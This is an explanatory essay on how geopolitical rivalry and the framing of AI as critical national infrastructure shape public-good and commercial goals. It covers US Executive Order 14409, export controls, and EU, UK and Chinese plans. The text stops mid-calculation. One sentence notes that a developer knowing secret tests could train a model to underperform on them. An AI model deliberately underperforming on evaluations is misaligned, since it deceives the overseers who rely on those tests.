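# How geopolitical rivalry and the treatment of AI as national infrastructure affect its public-good and commercial goals

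## What it means to call AI national infrastructure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in data centres full of specialised chips. For years researchers published most of their methods, and some leading organisations promised to work for everyone's benefit. Politicians and executives now often talk about AI in two other ways. In the *infrastructure frame*, models, chips and data centres are a system that the nation depends on and the state must secure, much like a power grid. In the *race frame*, AI development is a contest between nations, usually the United States and China, that one side must win.

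AI developers had both commercial and public-good goals before it became common to describe AI as a geopolitical contest or as national infrastructure. *Public-good goals* are those meant to benefit people in general, such as open knowledge, safety and wide access, whether or not they earn money. It is hard to tell whether rivalry between nations has shifted the balance between the two kinds of goals, partly because people use "public good", "infrastructure" and "security" loosely, and partly because the pursuit of profit and the fear of misuse could have produced the same changes.

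### Public goods and public-good goals

Economists mean something narrower by a public good. The economist Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the idea into modern economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, though its origins are older. A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably shut people out. Those two properties give four kinds of good, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) illustrates with everyday examples:

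| | Suppliers can shut people out | Suppliers cannot shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Common-pool goods: fish stocks, forests, groundwater |
| One person's use leaves no less for others | Club goods: streaming services, toll roads, cinemas | Public goods: national defence, street lighting, clean air, knowledge |

Samuelson expressed the difference between private and public goods algebraically. With bread, everyone's portions add up to the total: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X. With street lighting, each person gets the whole amount: x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. A seller who cannot exclude people who do not pay will recover little of what the lighting is worth to the street, so markets tend to supply too little of it. This is the standard argument for funding such goods through taxes.

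A published paper on how to train a model is a public good in this sense, because any number of people can read it and its authors cannot take it back. A model that a company sells by subscription is a club good, because the company can refuse anyone an account. It is not a pure club good, though, since each answer uses chip time that somebody else could have used. An *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, falls in between. Its parameters can be shared like published knowledge, but the hardware to run it is an ordinary private good. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore argues that open release alone will not give everyone access to AI, and that public money must also cover running and adapting models. Such a programme is usually called *public AI*, meaning computing, data or models that a government funds or provides for public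 purposes.

A company can pursue a public-good goal while selling a club good, for instance by testing its paid model for dangerous abilities. National defence is a textbook public good, and it depends heavily on secrecy. A government that closes off AI research for defence still supplies a public good, but only to its own country, and it withholds knowledge that people anywhere could have used.

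### Infrastructure, designation and securitisation

Infrastructure ordinarily means the shared equipment that other activities run on, but *critical* infrastructure is a legal category. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea to British and American theorists between the world wars, who asked which factories and systems bombers should hit to bring down an enemy's economy. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress applied the idea to protecting the United States, defining critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

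Officials have found that definition hard to apply because nearly everything is vital to somebody. The Department of Homeland Security's list of important assets grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. By May 2021, a reformed list held 1,404. Others asked to be included before AI companies did.

A *critical infrastructure designation* is a legal status for sectors whose failure would badly harm a country. It brings state protection and coordination. The United States has 16 such sectors, and most of the coordination is voluntary. Companies in these sectors can get security software, current threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But an AI sector would join a system in some disorder. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland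 Security ended the arrangements that companies and agencies had used to confer since 2006, and it didn't introduce a replacement until July 2026.

In the study of international relations, *securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed the concept in the 1990s. In their account, securitisation succeeds only when an audience accepts the claim, so a minister's talk of an AI race is weak evidence that anything has changed. To show a change, one also has to identify an exceptional measure and give some reason to think that people would otherwise have refused it.

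### AI inside infrastructure, and AI as infrastructure

People often confuse two claims about AI and critical infrastructure. One is that power companies, banks and hospitals use AI in critical systems, and the other is that AI is itself a critical system. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that AI and the grid depend on each other, since operators use AI to manage the grid and AI needs the grid to run. But the two claims assign responsibility differently.

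If AI is used inside infrastructure such as a water plant, the worry is that it will fail and harm the public, so the duties fall on whoever supplies or operates it. European Union law takes this approach. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that AI counts as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the EU has postponed the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027. If AI is itself the infrastructure, however, the worry is that someone will attack it, and the state owes the AI company protection.

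Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) makes the fullest case for designating AI itself, including models, as critical infrastructure. The advocacy group applies a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that coordinates the protection of such infrastructure. A sector must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must stand to gain from coordination. The group makes a good argument about concentration. A handful of companies supply the models that everyone else builds on, so a flaw in one model can spread widely. Its figures on use are weaker support. In a 2024 survey it cites, 64 percent of US federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use doesn't show that losing AI would be debilitating,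 since a civil servant who drafts memos with a chatbot could go back to typing them.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, distinguishes AI from the infrastructure it depends on, and does not accept that AI itself is critical infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he calls the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications, "probably critical", and describes AI as something people derive from them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly proposes AI data centres, not models, as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Britain has classed data centres and cloud operators as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, giving them a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost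 and protections from cyber criminals* also promoted the change as a way to raise investors' confidence, so the protective measure had a commercial purpose too.

### Where the two frames part

Officials often describe AI as both infrastructure and a race. The White House's *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2025), for example, refers to a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. These descriptions lead to different demands. If AI is infrastructure, citizens can ask of an AI company what they ask of a water company: keep the service running, let inspectors in, charge fairly and pay for the damage. But meeting any of these demands slows a company down in a race, where publishing results also helps the other side.

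*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strong form of the reasoning behind the race frame the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, at which point even a small lead would widen by itself, and they expect the leader to use that advantage to build weapons that no rival can counter. They also assume that the leader will keep control of its own systems, whereas a second group expects humanity to lose control. A third group expects AI to replace a good deal of human work without overturning the balance of power. To this group, the infrastructure frame makes sense but the strong race frame does not, because a country that comes second in AI would be no worse off than one that came second in electrification, which is not a catastrophe.

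In early 2026 the US government treated AI both as infrastructure and as a race. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that seven companies signed a pledge in March to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, so that households would not face higher bills. This is the kind of public duty that goes with infrastructure, though the companies took it on voluntarily. In January Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a memorandum quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Alignment means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth was treating AI as a race, and was willing to give up some safety for speed.

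Neither frame settles policy on its own. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want the critical infrastructure label partly so that companies and federal police can exchange more information about US citizens. Infrastructure status would then bring more secrecy and less accountability. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, start from the premise that advanced AI has become a strategic national asset, and they argue for independent oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a *covered frontier model*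 as one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Governments with little prospect of winning an AI race may settle for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI capacity that a state controls or can rely on without depending on foreign suppliers.

### Electricity or the bomb

Each of the two frames rests on an analogy. People who compare AI to electricity usually want it to be cheap, reliable and available everywhere. In many countries, regulators supervise what power companies charge and require them to connect every customer in their area. *If open source is to win, it must go public* draws on this tradition when it likens AI to highways, libraries, water and electricity, and calls for institutions answerable to the public to host and maintain models. Companies like the comparison too. When Britain granted the new status, Bruce Owen of Equinix, a data-centre operator, called digital infrastructure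 as fundamental as water, gas and electricity, though he was welcoming protection, not price controls. The analogy is incomplete because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a disk, and a thief could use a stolen model to hack a bank.

The nuclear analogy accounts for that danger. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it has prevailed over all the others. Gibbons cites an advisory commission that urged Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Because Hatz chose works that make the comparison, the review shows how many policies people can derive from it but not how common it is relative to the electricity analogy.

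In the nuclear analogy for AI, the wartime bomb project is a model for speed, state money and secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the non-proliferation treaty are models for inspection and for limits on who may hold the technology. In this comparison, many researchers treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. Nuclear power stations are a model for domestic safety law, in which an operator must show that risks stay below a set level, report accidents and carry liability. Power stations are also infrastructure, so someone who uses the nuclear analogy can end up asking for exactly the policies that treating AI as infrastructure would support.

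Even the case for secrecy looks doubtful in the literature Hatz reviews. Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies got through the security around the atomic bomb, and doubts that an AI project could keep its main ideas secret for long. Others argue that secrecy damages deliberation inside a government and trust between governments. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also inexact. Private companies lead in AI, the technology has thousands of civilian uses, chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a leaked model has no real nuclear counterpart. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it offers vocabulary and warnings and makes large proposals thinkable. That seems right, but it justifies using the analogy as a way of thinking, not as a template for policy.

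### Three explanations and what they predict

AI companies publish less about their best models than they once did, and some have loosened their safety promises. Many of those promises are in a *safety framework*, a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The possible explanations for these changes are rivalry between nations, profit, and fear of misuse. The most useful way to tell them apart is by when each would lead companies to make the changes.

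If geopolitics is the cause, changes should cluster after political shocks, such as new export controls or a rival country's breakthrough, and should affect competing companies in the same country at about the same time. Their effects should also depend on nationality, so that a domestic agency keeps access that a foreign university loses.

The profit explanation needs no such shock. If it is right, a company should become less open when it first has something valuable to sell or when a competitor gets close, whatever governments are doing. The timing of these changes should vary from company to company, and a company that has fallen behind might become more open to attract users. Safety promises should weaken when keeping them would delay a product.

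If fear of misuse explains the restrictions, they should follow evidence that a model has a new dangerous ability, cover the risky parts, and ease once defenders have caught up. This fear can also explain why a company becomes less open, but unlike the other explanations, it implies that the company should be strengthening its safety promises.

In April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the June executive order back to that decision. The capability came first, then the company's restriction, then the state's action, as we would expect if fear of misuse were the motive. But withholding a model also keeps it from competitors, so profit remains a possible motive.

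Timing is limited evidence of whether rivalry with China or commercial competition changed a company's behavior. The United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so a company that stopped publishing research in early 2023 could have been responding to either. Stated motives do not help much, because a company that wants subsidies or lighter rules has an incentive to talk about China whatever its actual motives.

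### From 2015 to 2026

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity as a whole. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model for fear of misuse, and within weeks it set up a profit-making arm. The chip controls and ChatGPT followed in late 2022. In 2024 Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure, and the Manhattan Project proposal reached Congress. In July 2025 President Trump ordered loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The electricity pledge, the Mythos announcement and Executive Order 14409 came between March and June 2026. On 23 November 2026, *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026)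 reported that Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centres abroad.

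## Laws, orders and state plans

A government can call AI a strategic asset without changing anyone's legal position. Statutes and export controls bind companies, but an executive order binds only the officials who answer to the president, and a national plan often binds nobody until a ministry attaches money or rules to it. The most detailed recent text is the US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which President Trump almost did not sign.

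### The signing Trump called off

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

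Here a president gave rivalry with China as his reason for holding back a safety measure, a clear example of the race frame. But some anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, points instead to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the order.

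According to the AFP report in The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Sacks warned Trump that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. He also feared that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Semafor's sources in *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* say that all three men persuaded the White House to drop the order.

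American AI companies disagreed about the order even though they all face the same Chinese competitors, so China can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had models of the kind the government wanted to test, favoured it. Musk and Zuckerberg, who reportedly opposed it, were running companies that had some catching up to do. The split seems to reflect commercial position more than concern about China, although it doesn't explain Trump's motives.

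He signed the order twelve days later, with the testing window cut from 90 days to 30. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* calls this the big difference between the two versions, and probably an improvement, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so that clause did not result from Sacks's intervention. The argument about China therefore accounts for at most a twelve-day delay and a review two-thirds shorter, and probably less, since technology companies had been lobbying for a window of only 14 days.

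### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order's opening section, as printed in the Federal Register, credits American leadership in AI to talent and to a refusal to regulate heavily, and it links cybersecurity to "global AI dominance". Most of the rest concerns defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the protection of military and civilian government systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could share what they know about software flaws and agree which to fix first. One clause has a clear public-good purpose. It requires CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had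 not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

The third section deals with frontier models, and gave officials until 1 August to set up a process. For a company with a new model, it works like this:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. They share the results with developers "as appropriate".
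2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides what makes a model a covered frontier model. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets.
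4. The company and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, although press summaries often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model to themselves, so a company that followed the whole process could wait much longer than 30 days before selling its model to everyone else.

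The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company that ignores the process breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or if the review were too short to find the problem. It also warns that government files containing sensitive details about models would be a tempting target for hackers.

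The 2026 order is about security against attackers, and what it leaves out matters as much for public-good goals. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, was partly about AI safety, including whether AI systems act in line with human values. The 2026 order's threshold measures only cyber abilities, so routinely misleading users would not make a model a covered frontier model.

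Three days after the order, Trump signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that it directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, and to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The earlier order had sought a process that could delay access for everyone else.

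### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The order spreads the design of the tests across three departments, but the director alone decides which models are covered. The federation also complains that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so a company that officials reject cannot show that it qualified.

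There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published test could show criminals which attacks work, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on them. Kahn also notes that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the obvious civilian alternative, may lack access to classified information and the necessary expertise in cyberattacks. But none of these concerns requires the same person to write the standard and apply it.

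The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and having the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Those centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. But they depend on the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests the simpler step of keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

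### How voluntary the framework proved

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but everyone lost access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to shut the service down. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

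Two weeks later, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned to open the models to all customers but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release around 8 July.

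The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in all but name. The order disclaims any such power, but the disclaimer covers only the order's third section and leaves the Commerce Department's existing export-control powers intact. The disclaimer can therefore be accurate even if the critics are right about how companies experience the system. OpenAI, for instance, had just seen a competitor lose its products. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one president exercising such a power in secret, without published rules or court review.

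The ban on foreigners may reflect the law available to officials more than rivalry between nations. If officials feared only misuse, they should have worried about Americans as much as foreigners, but the law they had available was export law, which works by nationality. RANE's analysts cite competition with China as a reason to oppose the restrictions, arguing that they slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell abroad. People have therefore used competition with China to argue both for closing models off and for releasing them.

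In early August officials finished the framework but did not publish it. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that representatives of more than ten companies went through it at the White House on 4 August. Officials told them that the tests would not cover open-weight models for now. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who explains that a scheme built on cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That makes sense for Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why American open-weight models are also exempt. Misuse is also a greater concern with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

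Five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the administration was using. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework's text was still unreleased. Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, adding that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

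### Would AI pass the test for critical infrastructure?

Executive Order 14409 provides for using covered AI models to protect critical infrastructure, but it does not designate AI as critical infrastructure. Trump could do that without Congress, because presidents organise the critical infrastructure sectors through directives, as the Congressional Research Service explains. As a 17th sector, AI would get a lead agency but would not automatically become subject to binding security rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to authorise those rules separately.

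The advocacy group argues that AI passes all four of CISA's tests. A stricter marker would give mixed results.

A sector must consist of assets that perform common functions. An AI sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would exclude power lines and telephone networks unless they directly serve AI computing. Much of this already falls within existing sectors, such as information technology and communications, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, where an American designation has no force. The American Security Project's proposal to designate only data centres would create a more coherent sector, but it leaves out the models, where Americans for Responsible Innovation sees the most concentrated risk.

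Losing the sector must also be debilitating, and the group's evidence for this is broad. The US armed forces have made Maven, a targeting and command system from the company Palantir, a permanent programme. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, power companies use it to predict when equipment will fail, and 51 percent of professional programmers in a 2025 survey used AI tools daily. But a bank's fraud detector is usually a specialised program rather than a chatbot company's frontier model, and it would keep working if OpenAI went offline. So part of the evidence that AI is essential concerns a different kind of system from the evidence that a few suppliers control it. Federal AI contracts, which the group puts at $675 million in the year to August 2023, were less than a thousandth of federal contract spending. Corruption is a greater danger than loss, because someone who tampered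 with a widely used coding model could plant flaws in thousands of programs before anyone noticed. Frontier models don't clearly pass this test yet, though they are getting closer.

The case is stronger on the gap in existing rules. Older security rules were not designed for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, or distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The June order covers part of the gap, but only for cyber abilities and companies that choose to take part. Distillation is an awkward example, though, because when a Chinese company distils an American model, the American company loses its commercial advantage but no hospital loses its service. Protecting companies from distillation under the heading of critical infrastructure would use public resources to defend a private asset.

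Finally, the sector must stand to gain from coordination, which depends on who coordinates it. The group wants CISA to lead on cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) predicts bureaucratic trouble over the choice, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large parts in AI policy. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes CISA as having shrinking resources and a diminished role. AI would also become a sector just as CISA is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems that enemies are most likely to attack, which Andersen, its acting director, calls "crown jewels", according to GovCIO Media.

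By early December 2026, AI was still not on the list. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force, and cited experts who thought this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. On 3 December, Pendleton and colleagues argued that AI was spreading through critical infrastructure faster than operators could make it safe. They are concerned with AI inside power grids and water systems, a problem officials can address without adding AI to the list.

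### Attacks on data centres

The strongest argument for protecting data centres is that they have already been attacked. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, reported that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost services, and the company advised them to move their work to other regions. SC Media cites recent attacks on data centres as evidence that AI-related assets are vulnerable to physical as well as digital threats.

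These attacks show that data centres can pass the debilitation test, which is a narrower conclusion than that the whole AI sector should be designated. It is also the American Security Project's position and, in effect, Britain's. The buildings in the Gulf housed ordinary cloud services, such as storage and business software, so customers would have suffered even if nobody there had been running AI models. The attacks also show the limits of a domestic label, since a CISA warning would do little to stop a drone over Bahrain. Protection for sites abroad comes from air defence, diplomacy or a second copy of the data somewhere else. Trump is reportedly interested in stopping American companies from building AI data centres overseas, which would be one answer but would hurt countries that hoped to host them.

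### The American plan and the chip controls

The texts in which governments describe their AI strategies differ greatly in legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, from October 2022 | Binding on exporters | Keep advanced chips and the tools to make them from China |
| British status for data centres, September 2024 | Government policy, with no new duties for operators | Protect data centres and reassure investors |
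| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Commission policy paper that needs later laws and budgets | More computing power, data, skills and use of AI |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommendations to federal agencies | Fewer rules, more data centres, exports of American AI |
| China's AI development plan, July 2017 | Guidance to ministries and provinces | A leading world position by 2030 |
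| China's AI+ initiative, August 2025 | Guidance to ministries and provinces | Use of AI throughout the economy |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Guidance to the whole state | Technological self-reliance and wide use of AI |

The AI Action Plan presents AI as a race in its title, *Winning the Race*. Its more than 90 recommendations cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It encourages open-weight models, calls for research into how AI systems work and recommends that American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. It also urges operators of critical infrastructure to use AI in their own cyber defences, according to CyberScoop, and calls for a centre where companies could exchange warnings about threats to AI. Andersen was still discussing plans for that centre seven months later, in February 2026, so a recommendation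 in a national plan is weak evidence that anything has happened.

In contrast, the export controls took effect at once. The Commerce Department justified them by saying that advanced chips could help China's military, and tightened them a year later. They are the clearest case of rivalry overriding profit, because they stopped American companies from selling to willing customers. The policy has since loosened. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, a condition that does not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

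The history of the controls also explains why the June action against Anthropic was so surprising. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Trump's officials scrapped the rule that May, saying it burdened American innovation, but a year later they used export law to take a model away from its users.

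### Britain and the European Union

In 2024 Britain designated data centres, and not AI models, as critical national infrastructure. This let ministers avoid the argument about whether a chatbot is vital, but it does nothing about the risks in the models. The decision also required little of operators in return for the state's help. A cybersecurity bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 would require larger data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents, as people expect water companies to do.

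The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan comes closest to treating AI as shared infrastructure. It proposes up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also aims to improve access to data and train more specialists. The plan is competitive too, since the Commission wants Europe to be a leader in AI, but much of the concern behind it is about dependence on foreign suppliers, most of them American. The gigafactories will not end that dependence soon if they run on American chips.

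Unlike the plan, the EU's AI Act is binding. The Standard contrasts the voluntary American approach with the Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. The EU imposed these duties without declaring AI critical infrastructure, using ordinary product safety law as a model.

### What China's plans ask for

Many analysts say that Beijing treats AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that raises productivity across many industries as electricity did, while Washington is racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. If they are right, much of the talk of a race rests on a misreading of the other side. We can check their claim against what the Chinese government has published. We would expect it to set AGI as a target and concentrate resources on it if China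 were racing to build it, and to set targets for the use of AI if China saw the technology as similar to electricity.

The AI+ initiative fits the second description well. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70 percent use in key fields by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The fields include science, industry, consumer services and government, and none of the targets depends on reaching AGI before the United States. The text also describes AI as an international public good that should benefit humanity, though a government can say this without committing to anything.

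The older plan, from 2017, is harder to fit into this picture. It called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for both world leadership and a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, from October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other key technologies. Theorists of securitisation look for just such measures. The proposals came after the American chip controls and may be partly a response to them.

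The usual Chinese term for AGI does appear in official language. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But people also use the term for general-purpose AI, such as the large models already on sale, and the Politburo did not define it. Some Chinese companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI. A secret state programme to build it would not appear in a public plan, so the absence of AGI from the AI+ targets is only modest evidence that the state is not pursuing it.

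The claim is therefore half right. China's published plans prioritize using AI widely and do not treat AGI as the end goal, but they are still plans to compete, above all for industrial strength and independence from American suppliers. The American plan is also more similar than it looks, because it too is largely about adoption, power supply and exports. China has stronger rules on release than the United States says it wants. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, but they make it hard to argue that competing in AI rules out checking models before release.

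### Powers, reasons and effects

Official vocabulary is an unreliable guide to what governments want. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". A researcher who counts references to superintelligence in American documents will find a sudden rise that month, but the rise will not show whether the government has started trying to build it.

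On the same day, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord with the White House. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, presents it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

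Documents like these are good evidence of the powers officials have and the reasons they are willing to give in public, but they would have misled anyone who used them to predict events. On 2 June, Executive Order 14409 provided for a voluntary process, yet by the end of the month one company had withdrawn its models and another had postponed a launch. To measure the order's effect, researchers would need to know which models officials tested, which releases they held back, who received early access, and what the companies would have done if left alone. By mid-October the White House had not published even the rules.

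## Who pays, who owns and who gets access

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta own much of the world's large-scale computing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their planned 2026 spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

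Governments did not order this spending, and the four companies compete for many of the same customers. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. The pursuit of profit explains these facts well enough without rivalry with China. But governments influence what companies can build and what they owe in return, so the terms of public support are a better test than the size of the companies' budgets of whether AI is being treated as national infrastructure.

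### About 145 to one

The main US programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 to promote American dominance in AI. In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that federal agencies would put $5 billion into AI for science, as Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports. Dividing the four companies' plans by this pledge gives

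$720–740 billion ÷ $5 billion ≈ 144–148,

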